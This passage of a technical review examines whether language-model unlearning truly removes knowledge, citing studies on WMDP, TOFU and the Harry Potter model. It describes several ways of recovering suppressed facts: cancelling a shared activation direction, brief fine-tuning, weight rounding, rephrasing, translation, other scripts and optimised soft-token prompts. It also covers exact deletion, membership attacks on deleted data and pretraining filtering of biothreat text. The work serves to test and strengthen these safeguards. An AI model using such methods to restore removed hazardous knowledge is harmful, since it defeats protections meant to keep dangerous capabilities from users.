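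Dang and colleagues looked for the shared shift inside the model by measuring the average difference between the hidden vectors of an unlearned model and those of the original. They then cancelled the change along that direction. In the version that adds a random vector, this raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8% to 62.8%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. They computed the direction from biology texts alone, but cancelling it also raised accuracy on cybersecurity from 25.3% to 41.2%, compared with 43.3% for the original model. Fine-tuning on five documents from the cybersecurity forget set also raised accuracy on biology to 58.1%.

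A single direction explains so much here because the method adds the same vector to everything the model is supposed to forget. The result is weaker evidence about methods that work on the outputs. Measuring the direction also requires the original model.

In the same experiments, brief fine-tuning failed to recover knowledge that one model still had. This version used a vector associated with truthful answers instead of a random one. It scored 29.7% on biology after unlearning and 25.3% after fine-tuning on five biology documents, so a short relearning test would have missed the remaining knowledge. Cancelling the shared direction raised its score to 62.8%.

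### Recovery or new learning

The last row of the TOFU table helps separate recovery from new learning. Chen and colleagues took a model that had never seen the forgotten authors and fine-tuned it exactly as they did the unlearned models. Training on forgotten authors raised its score by 0.017, compared with 0.315 for the RMU model, so nearly all of the RMU model's gain was recovery.

Tests on WMDP usually lack a comparison with the same model trained without the dangerous knowledge, though developers can make such a model by filtering the pretraining data. Testing on facts that are independent of the retrained ones is a substitute, and it controls for guessing from related facts. It doesn't rule out that the model got better at multiple-choice questions in general, which could raise the score of any model that unlearning had left producing nonsense. But only a model that still knew the answers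 could go from near 25%, the score for random guessing, back to almost its original score.

How fast a model relearns the facts it forgot is harder to interpret. A model may learn a fact quickly because it once knew it, or only because it is familiar with the names, the possible answers and the form of the question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these causes using 576 invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer. A second copy saw the same names, answers and sentence forms equally often, but never the fact itself. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts until they had partly forgotten the first ones, and Zhou measured how quickly they relearned each fact.

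The copies that had once known a fact relearned it faster than the copies with matched exposure. Averaged over the first few updates, their gain in log-odds was 0.177 larger, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.2. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question cannot explain the difference. Relearning also took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen in any form.

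That is a small effect, and Zhou needed 192 facts and three training runs to establish it. The forgetting was accidental and incomplete. The copies that had known the facts still had a slight lead when relearning began, but adjusting for this lead did not remove the advantage. When Zhou tried to force complete forgetting, the model stopped working properly. If deliberate unlearning left traces of a similar size, a relearning test with a handful of facts could easily miss them.

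### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Singh and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that this rounding can bring back knowledge that several unlearning methods had apparently removed. Rounding uses no training data, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. The test therefore doesn't need a comparison with a model that was never taught that knowledge.

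Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can undo unlearning if the method changed each weight only a little. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and unlearning changed a typical one by 0.001. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values with gaps of 0.133, so only about one weight in 133 rounds to a different value than it would have in the original model. With eight bits the gaps are 0.0078, and about one in eight changes.

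The argument is incomplete, because a weight that does land on a different value moves by the whole gap between allowed values. In four bits, that is 133 times the original change. If the weights lie evenly between the allowed values, the average change stays the same and rounding only adds noise to it. An unlearning effect spread consistently over thousands of weights could therefore survive, so the outcome depends on the model and researchers have to measure it. After longer unlearning with JensUn, the model answered none of the forgotten questions at either eight or four bits. This shows that JensUn's effect does not depend on fine differences in the weights, but a large change, like a small one, can hide knowledge without removing it.

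### What predicts durability

The amount that unlearning changes a model internally is a poor predictor of whether the model will resist fine-tuning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive the model's error on the forget set is to each weight, before and after unlearning, and took the relative difference. They then fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded how much WMDP accuracy returned.

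The models that had changed more recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is trivial, because three methods had barely altered the model and left it with nothing to recover. Five had changed it a great deal on the forget set but little on general text, and these models regained between 6 and 30 percentage points, with RMU regaining 27. The last three had damaged the model so badly that it regained about one point at most, so a developer who looked only at recovery would rate these models among the most durable.

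Other researchers had proposed the distance between the old and new weights as a predictor. Chen and colleagues object that a random or destructive change can also be large, and suggest looking at which weights moved. They call a weight important for forgetting if it is large and its input is more active on forgotten text than on retained text:

F = |w| · x_f / x_r

Here w is the weight, and x_f and x_r are the typical activities of its input on the two kinds of text. Swapping x_f and x_r gives R, the importance for retention. The score is the cosine between the squared weight changes and F, minus the cosine between those changes and R. The reasoning is that gradient descent never changes a weight whose input is inactive on the fine-tuning data, so an edit to that weight stays in place.

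They compared both predictors on 30 unlearned models that still worked properly, fine-tuned on retained and forgotten authors together. Higher scores predicted less recovery, with a rank correlation of −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. The 30 models included some made by a method that Chen and colleagues had designed around the same principle. Without these, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score mainly distinguishes concentrated edits from diffuse ones and is much less reliable at ranking diffuse methods such as NPO and RMU against each other.

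Their own method sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. On TOFU, even fine-tuning on both sets raised extraction strength only from 0.055 to 0.104. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 58.3% to 42.9% and stayed low, at 41.7%, after fine-tuning on retained data. However, the model still scored well above chance, and its score on a general-knowledge exam had dropped by 12 points.

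Xiao and colleagues looked at directions in the hidden layers. They found the principal components of the feed-forward activity on the forget set, which are the directions in which it varies most from one token to the next. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning changed mainly these, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less along the minor components. Their linearised analysis gives the share recovered after T steps as approximately

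1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered by 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 2.3%. The analysis assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

They then removed the dominant components from the quantity that unlearning is meant to change, so that unlearning had to work through the minor ones. To check that the choice of components mattered, they also tried removing the same number of middle-ranking components or random directions instead. All the models in the table combine MLP Breaking with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the gradients.

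| Directions removed | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Dominant | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

Only removing the dominant components helped. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the smaller rise after retraining, which on cybersecurity was 5.7 points instead of 17.0. That overstates the benefit, because the other models started below 25% and the first few points of their rise only took them back to the level of guessing. The final scores, 31.6% with the removal and 37.2% without it, are a fairer comparison. Most of the protection came from CIR, which alone reduced the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. Without CIR, removing the dominant components made little difference,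 and the RMU model still returned to 53.9%.

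## Reaching a suppressed fact from a different prompt

Relearning tests change the weights, but most people who use a language model can only change the prompt. Many prompts can lead a model to the same answer, much as many cues lie in one basin of attraction of a Hopfield network. An unlearning method trains on only some of those prompts. Dinh and colleagues distinguish between recall that fails because the cue doesn't match the stored key and recall that fails because the content is missing even though the cue matches. A wrong answer to one prompt doesn't show which failure occurred.

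### One fact under ten phrasings

Suppose a linear associator returns the same value v for ten phrasings of a question, and the keys of any two phrasings have a cosine of 0.3. (This example is a calculation from the linear theory, not a published experiment.) The smallest weight change that cancels the response to the first phrasing is

W′ = W − v k₁ᵀ

The response to any other phrasing is then v − 0.3v, or 70% of the original. If the developer cancels n phrasings at once, each of the others keeps 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3n) of its original response.

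| Phrasings cancelled | Response left at each of the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 9 | 21% |

The model still gives the right answer only if that answer outscores every other. Suppose the next-best answer scores half as much as the right answer originally did. After the developer cancels two phrasings, the model still answers the other eight correctly. After three, it answers none of the ten correctly, so a test of all ten would indicate complete forgetting even though 44% of the original response remains at seven of them.

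A translation may overlap less with the English phrasings. If its key has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the ten English keys, cancelling the responses to all ten phrasings still leaves 73% of the response to the translation. The developer could instead make a much larger edit against a single phrasing, with key k₁. But cancelling the other nine this way would mean subtracting 3.3 times the original response from the response to the first phrasing. The edit would also disturb every unrelated fact whose key overlaps with k₁.

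### Fitting the data without forming basins

The example assumes known overlaps. In a trained network nobody chooses them, and a good fit to the training data does not guarantee that basins exist. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, use autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, to explain why. The function f(x) = x reproduces every training image perfectly, but it also returns a damaged image unchanged. An autoencoder works as a memory only if repeatedly feeding its output back in moves inputs near a stored image towards that image.

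We can check whether a stored image has a basin of attraction from the network's derivatives at that image. One pass through the network turns a small error e into approximately Je, where J is the matrix of those derivatives. Repeated passes shrink the error to zero if every eigenvalue of J is below 1 in absolute value. In one dimension, a slope of 0.5 halves the error on each pass, and a slope of 2 doubles it. A function with either slope can fit the stored point exactly, but only the one with slope 0.5 has a basin around it.

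Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 photographs, and all 500 met the condition. The network often recovered the original even when half of the image was corrupted, but some corrupted images led to a different, similar-looking photograph. A smaller network trained on two-dimensional data did not always recall the nearest stored item, because the borders between its basins did not follow ordinary distance.

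Low training error therefore doesn't indicate how wide the basins are, and two similar cues may lead to different memories. The eigenvalue test doesn't apply to an ordinary language model, because the model isn't trained to reproduce its prompt or run until its output stops changing. Here, a basin can only mean the set of prompts that produce a given answer, and researchers have to map it by trying prompts.

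### The model that forgot Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt to remove a whole subject from a language model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for about one GPU-hour, compared with the 184,000 GPU-hours used to pretrain it.

They wanted the model to continue text from the books as if it had never read them, and combined two ways of estimating those continuations. In one, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and then lowered the score of every word that the copy favoured more than the original did:

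generic score = original score − 5 × max(0, copy's score − original score)

In the other, they replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then trained the model to make those same predictions on the unaltered text. In associative memory terms, they kept the cues and changed the values stored under them.

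Eldan and Russinovich tested the result on 300 prompts, each based on a random passage from the books. A familiarity score, which gave extra weight to details unique to the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while general abilities barely changed. But the test prompts came from the same books as the training text, so the score mostly measured recall close to the cues that training had changed. They also found a few leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They warned that their prompts could miss other routes to the knowledge, and released the model so that others could look for such routes.

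Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten informal prompts. Two produced explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two came close. Two of the ten were identical except for a final full stop, but only one of the replies named the series. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails to elicit a fact once may elicit it on another try.

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that the model answered correctly when they asked the same questions in Russian. In English, the right answers had become less likely but were still clearly more likely than wrong ones. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased the questions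 by hand and used the standard chat format. They suspect that unlearning had overfitted the model to prompts followed by a blank line.

The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that, for a large body of text, performance on average prompts may be a fairer standard than performance against a determined adversary. That standard may be enough for a developer who wants to make accidental copying rare, but meeting it cannot establish removal. Users can also ask a question in Russian or in the usual chat format without intending an attack.

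### Does entanglement predict what leaks?

If related facts help to cue one another, facts with many connections should be harder to suppress. In *The Limits of Obliviate*, Shah and Le (2025) tested this idea on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters: OPT-2.7B, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to make the models forget Harry Potter and US senators. One unlearning method was Eldan and Russinovich's, and the other combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text. They had GPT-4 rewrite 300 prompts about Harry Potter in three ways each: as an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority.

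To measure entanglement, they built a graph of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events from the books, with links between those that appear in the same chapters. A prompt's score is

Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

where the sum covers the names in the prompt, freq(n) is how often a name occurs there, and hops(n) is its distance in the graph from the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions a central figure once, and something two links away once, scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The score thus describes the prompt and not the model's weights, and it rises with every name that someone adds.

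Before unlearning, its correlation with factual recall was between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on how the prompt was framed. It fell to between 0.19 and 0.26 after Eldan and Russinovich's method, and to between −0.20 and −0.22 after gradient ascent. Even a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in recall.

Shah and Le also combined several graph measures in a statistical model to predict recall. The model was right 76% of the time on the subjects it was fitted to. When they fitted it to one subject and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 64% for senators and 59% for Harry Potter. Each measure alone did little better than chance.

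These results are much weaker than those in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Harry Potter and one unlearning method and reported a correlation of 0.77. The earlier version also concluded that larger models resist persuasive prompts better. For senators, larger models tended to resist less well after one unlearning method, and resistance was almost unrelated to size after the other. With only four models, neither result was statistically significant.

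In a more informative experiment, Shah and Le added names to 100 low-scoring prompts and removed names from 100 high-scoring ones. The table gives factual recall before and after the change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the prompts | Eldan and Russinovich's method | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Names added | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The linear associator suggests why the two methods might respond in opposite ways, though nobody has checked this explanation inside the models. Gradient ascent directly lowers the model's response to text full of these names, so the suppression should be stronger for prompts that resemble that text than for vaguer ones. Eldan and Russinovich's gentler method may leave enough of the old response for a fuller cue to improve recall, as it does in an ordinary associative memory.

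The recall figures are also hard to interpret. One rewritten prompt named a spell, two companions and a battle, which a model not trained on the books could repeat. Shah and Le did not test such a model. They also had other language models grade the replies by estimating what percentage of each reply was objectively verifiable. They did not tell the graders to check whether the reply contained anything the model was supposed to forget, so a true statement on another subject would also count. For senators, Eldan and Russinovich's method had lowered recall by only 5 and 8 percentage points in the two largest of the four models, which left little suppressed knowledge to recover in those models.

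### Other scripts, languages and routes

Experiments with retrained references give clearer answers. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models a set of facts, mostly in one language at a time, made them forget some of these in the same language, and then tested 174 combinations of language and script. They calculated the share of access left as

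(p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_original − p_reference)

where p is the average probability of the correct answer and the reference never learned the forget set. They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the gap in the language of unlearning, so that a harsher method would not look better merely for being harsher. SimNPO, in the table, is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
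|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Removal above 100% means the model fell below the reference. Removal varied widely around the averages, and in the worst language RMU left three quarters of the access. That may be a large share of a small amount, because training had raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the language of training.

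Even writing the same question in a different script can recover a suppressed fact. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi's own script. The expected answer was the same in both cases.

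Wording within a language can matter as well. In another example from Skow and colleagues, the probability of the right answer after unlearning was 0.827 for one English phrasing of a question and 0.621 for another. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) regard a failure on a single phrasing as weak evidence, so they average each score over a question and three rewordings. They tested six methods on Llama 3.1 8B in ten languages and found that a fact unlearned in one language was not completely forgotten in the others. They had taught the model every fact in all ten languages, so it may have stored ten associations and lost one. Separate storage cannot explain most of Skow and colleagues' results, because most of their models had learned the facts in a single language.

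Shao and colleagues also tried to make a model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the rest, but the forgetting spread to the other languages. Partial overlap between keys would produce both failures, because an edit in one language would weaken the fact in the others without fully removing it.

Shared words may account for some of the overlap. The paper that introduced CIR, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), made a small Llama model forget the capital of France. About half of the effect carried over to languages with similar words for "is", such as German and Spanish, but little carried over to Russian or Portuguese. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so the relationship between languages doesn't explain the transfer by itself. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports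 that transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. In the ten-phrasing example, it would be equal in both directions because cosine is symmetric. Keys of different lengths or a network's nonlinear layers could break that symmetry.

Skow and colleagues found that training on forget examples in every language did more damage to retained facts. They instead chose a few languages whose internal vectors best matched those of the others. This lowered the average remaining access to the forgotten facts in the other languages by 8% to 27%, compared with treating all choices of languages equally. The languages that worked best individually did not always make the best set. The linear theory predicts this, since cancelling a second cue adds little if it overlaps heavily with the first.

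A question can also ask for a fact indirectly, such as where the writer of a certain book was born, without naming the writer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that answers to such multi-step questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Some of these answers may be deductions from facts the model was meant to retain, and only a retrained reference model can show how many.

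### When the input contains the answer

The main objection to evidence from prompts is that a flexible enough input can make a model produce text it never learned. Chen, Xu and colleagues showed this with soft tokens, input vectors that need not correspond to any word. Someone with the model's weights picks a target text and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the model produces it.

On TOFU, a Llama 2 model that had learned about the invented authors needed 2.95 soft tokens on average to produce an answer. A model that had never seen the authors needed 3.07, and models treated with seven unlearning methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test could not detect whether a model had the knowledge or had lost it, and the results don't show that unlearning failed.

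Chen, Xu and colleagues then chose strings of random characters as targets. A single soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. A rough calculation shows that one soft token has ample room for 150 characters. Each character was one of 94 symbols, so 150 of them contain about 980 bits. An input vector in these models has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The search that adjusts the vector is also given the target text.

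A prompt made of ordinary words is less able to supply the text itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized only if they can find a prompt that produces it exactly and has fewer tokens than the text. There are far fewer short prompts than long texts, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all the nine-token prompts together can produce at most one in 50,000 of the possible ten-token texts. As expected, none of the 100 random strings they tested passed, and neither did sentences from news articles published after the models' training.

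They applied the same test to a model during unlearning on TOFU. After 16 steps of gradient ascent, the model could no longer complete any forgotten answer word for word, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. This is better evidence that information remained, though a model that never learned a predictable sentence might also produce it from a short prompt. To control for this, one can run the same search, with the same effort, on a model that never saw the forget set and count only the difference.

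Another safeguard is to optimize the prompt without using the correct answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this in a separate test of the Harry Potter model, optimizing prompts only to make the model reply affirmatively. With these prompts, the original model gave 57% of the correct answers and the unlearned one gave 50%. The prompts could not have supplied those answers, but a model not trained on the books might have guessed some of them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure how many.

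## Systems built so that removal can be shown

Prompts, probes and fine-tuning can reveal that a model still holds some knowledge. If they find nothing, the auditor may not have tried the right test. Some researchers therefore build systems designed so that an auditor can tell what a deletion removes. They store items as a sum from which each can be subtracted, keep them in a separate list, or keep the content out of the weights from the start.

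### Keeping the sums

Subtracting a pattern from Hebbian weights is exact, but the same subtraction fails for weights fitted to reduce error, because each fitted term depends on all the items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the sums from which they calculate the fitted weights. Their network first turns each image into a list of features φ, using filters that they designed by hand before seeing any data. It then fits the output weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

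W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

Here y is a vector that encodes the image's label, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each image adds one term to G and one to B. Deleting an image means subtracting its two terms and solving for W again.

In the two-key example, the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have values 10 and 5, so B is (11, 8) and G has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). With a negligible penalty, the solution is the fitted matrix (5, 8.75). Subtracting the first pair's terms leaves B = (5, 0) and a G with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The solution is then (5, 0), which matches the retrained reference, whereas dropping a term from the fitted matrix itself gave (5, −3.75). Subtraction works here because each item has its own term in the sums, even though the two items still share the weights.

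Training usually also involves choices that these sums don't record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose λ from a list of eight values by testing each on validation images. They also have the model label 44,000 unlabelled images in three rounds, refitting it after each. A deletion can change a close choice, and one changed label affects every later fit. If the deletion changes the weights by Δ, the gap between an image's two highest scores changes by at most √2 ‖φ‖ ‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. An image whose top label leads by more than that keeps its label, so only the other images need rechecking.

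In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, this procedure gave the same model as retraining every time, apart from rounding errors. Some of the model's own labels changed after deletions, so the rechecking was necessary. The procedure involves no randomness once the features are fixed, so an auditor can confirm any deletion by retraining and comparing the weights. The lack of randomness also protects it against people who study the published model before choosing what to delete, a strategy that can defeat methods that reuse random choices.

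The guarantee comes with a large drop in accuracy. With hand-designed features, the model classified 49.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper's backdoor experiment. Features from a large pretrained network raised the figure to 98%, but the guarantee then covers only the data used after pretraining, so the method cannot delete a photograph used in pretraining. Learned features provide most of the accuracy, but they also make the influence of different images hard to separate.

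### What an exact deletion gives away

Exact deletion makes the new model independent of the deleted data, but it doesn't hide which data someone deleted. The change in the weights is

W′ − W = (G′ + λI)⁻¹ Σ φ(φᵀW − yᵀ)

where G′ is the sum after the deletion and Σ covers only the deleted images. Anyone with both versions of the model can therefore check whether a particular image fits the change, much as comparing old and new Hopfield weights reveals a subtracted pattern.

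Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 256 small, deliberately overfitted models, deleting a random tenth of the data from each. With only the new model, a membership attack did no better than chance. With both versions, it ranked a deleted record above another record 95.3% of the time for batches of 250 deletions and 99.98% of the time for single deletions. With other features and datasets, the batch figure ranged from 89% to 98%. At one false alarm per thousand records, the attack still identified 11–36% of the deleted ones. Publishing only the predicted labels, without scores, brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. The researchers did not test adding noise to the weights, which could hide the deletions.

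### Subtracting a fact from a running memory

*Kathleen Remembers* applies subtraction to a language model that reads text one byte at a time. The model's main network keeps only a fading summary of what it has read, so the design adds an associative memory, a single vector of 2,048 numbers. At each position, the model forms a key from the preceding seven bytes, combines it with the next byte, and adds the result to the vector, scaled by a small learned gate. Erasing a fact means recomputing what its bytes added to the vector and subtracting it.

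The test text contained five facts scattered through random filler. Each fact was a six-byte key followed by a six-byte value. The table shows the percentage of value bytes the model produced correctly when given the key. Chance is 3.8%.

| Length of text | Before erasing | Erased fact | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes, as in training | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% |

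The other facts became slightly easier to recall, as expected when crosstalk falls. When tested alone, the associative memory also scored at chance on the erased fact, so the main network was not just overriding the memory's output.

A complete deletion must also cover the writes for the seven bytes after the fact, because their keys contain some of the fact's last bytes. Another version of the memory weakens all earlier writes a little with each new one. Erasing an old fact from that version would require subtracting an equally weakened copy, since subtracting the full amount would leave a negative trace, as it does in a Hopfield network.

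The memory holds only what the model has read in the current text. Facts learned in training are in ordinary weights, so this subtraction can't remove them. The subtraction also requires the original wording of the fact, because the keys come from that wording.

### Estimating what to subtract

Ordinary trained weights come with no record of what each item contributed. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, estimate the contribution from the finished network. They run the network on the data to be forgotten and on reference data, and for each layer they add up xxᵀ over its inputs x, which gives Σ⁺ for the forgotten data and Σ⁻ for the reference data. They take the forgotten data's component of the weight matrix W to be

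W⁺ = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

and subtract αW⁺, where α is the strength of the edit. The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions that no input uses. The edit weakens each direction in proportion to the forgotten data's share of the activity there. A direction that only the forgotten data use shrinks by a fraction α, and one that both use equally shrinks by half of that.

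In the two-key example, the formula gives W⁺ = (0, 12.5). Subtracting it at full strength gives (5, −3.75), the same wrong result as dropping a term. A strength of 0.7 would give exactly (5, 0), but that strength depends on the answers to both keys, and a second forgotten item would usually need a different strength.

Kwon and colleagues found a similar conflict when they removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the table, the first score measures how closely the model's accuracy matches that of a retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match. The second measures how clearly the hidden layers separate forgotten images from retained ones.

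| Model | Match in accuracy | Separation in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.999 | 0.410 |
| Edited, α = 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.611 |
| Edited, α = 1 | 0.930 | 0.379 |

The edit strength that best matched the retrained model's accuracy left the edited model's hidden layers further from the reference than the full-strength edit did. At α = 0.6, no direction shrinks by more than 60%, so multiplying the edited weights by a suitable matrix restores the originals exactly. The edit therefore weakens the forgotten component without erasing it, although this reversal isn't a practical attack because calculating the matrix requires Σ⁺ and Σ⁻. At α = 1, the layer loses the directions that only the forgotten data use.

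Kwon and colleagues also edited a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, using a different edit strength in each layer. On a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1, word-for-word memorization fell to 0.028. The edit took about two minutes and roughly a thirtieth of the computation of gradient-based methods. Membership attacks could still partly distinguish the edited model from the retrained one. The edited model scored 0.645 on a privacy scale where 1 means the attacks can't distinguish the two, while three gradient-based methods scored above 0.92.

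These tests all use the language model's outputs, which aren't enough to tell whether the facts were removed or only suppressed, and Kwon and colleagues did not fine-tune the model to see whether the facts returned. They also state that their method finds a part of the finished network that works separately, rather than reconstructing what training on the forgotten data added. When they replaced W in the formula with the actual change from fine-tuning, the memorization score was 0.617 instead of 0.028. They attribute this to errors that build up because editing one layer changes the inputs of the next. The results show that a quick edit can stop recall with fairly little damage, but not that it removes the facts.

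### Keeping items in a separate store

A list of items makes estimation unnecessary. A modern Hopfield network keeps each pattern in its own column of a matrix X, without adding the patterns together. From a state ξ it calculates

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The softmax function turns the similarities between ξ and the stored patterns into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network returns the weighted average of the patterns. A larger β gives the closest match more weight. Deleting a pattern's column leaves exactly the network that would exist if that pattern had never been stored, and no other column changes. However, the store grows with every pattern added, while a Hebbian matrix stays the same size.

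Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, attach such a store to an image classifier that predicts attributes such as a person's age group. They first train the classifier on everyone's photographs, then use its internal features to compute and store one summary vector, or prototype, for each person. An added network feeds what it retrieves from the store into the classifier's predictions. When someone asks to be forgotten, the system deletes that person's prototype and briefly retrains the model, using one other photograph of the person and the retained data. This was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining from scratch, not counting the time to prepare the prototypes.

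Fan and colleagues caution that deleting a person's prototype does not by itself remove all information about that person from the classifier's weights, because the classifier learned from their photographs before the store existed. Those photographs may also have slightly influenced other people's prototypes, which the same classifier computed. The brief retraining is meant to deal with what remains in the weights, but it is approximate, like the methods in earlier sections. Fan and colleagues describe their results as empirical evidence, not as a guarantee of complete removal.

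A separate store therefore solves the problem of shared weights only for information that the main network never learned, so the developer has to keep that information out of the main network's training data.

### Leaving the content out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. A blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two of its terms. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8–9% of the data. The other version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

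They measured the models' knowledge with the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above chance, so they adapted the questions into two sets. The first contained only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at chance.

The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its hidden activity on dangerous text is at right angles to the original activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if those models had no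 hidden knowledge for it to expose.

Although filtering removed the knowledge, the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the ability to use supplied knowledge could be useful for models that run on a company's own servers. The company could keep the sensitive material in a database and open it only to trusted users. Unlike with Fan and colleagues' classifier, the main network would not have learned the material first.

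A filter that classifies whole documents can miss relevant passages in otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained on token-filtered data and predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

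How long a filtered model takes to relearn what was removed depends heavily on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, then fine-tuned the models on biomedical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens each model needed before it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried active suppression, following every 50th pretraining step with one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each model's error on the correct answers exceeded the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning.

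| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

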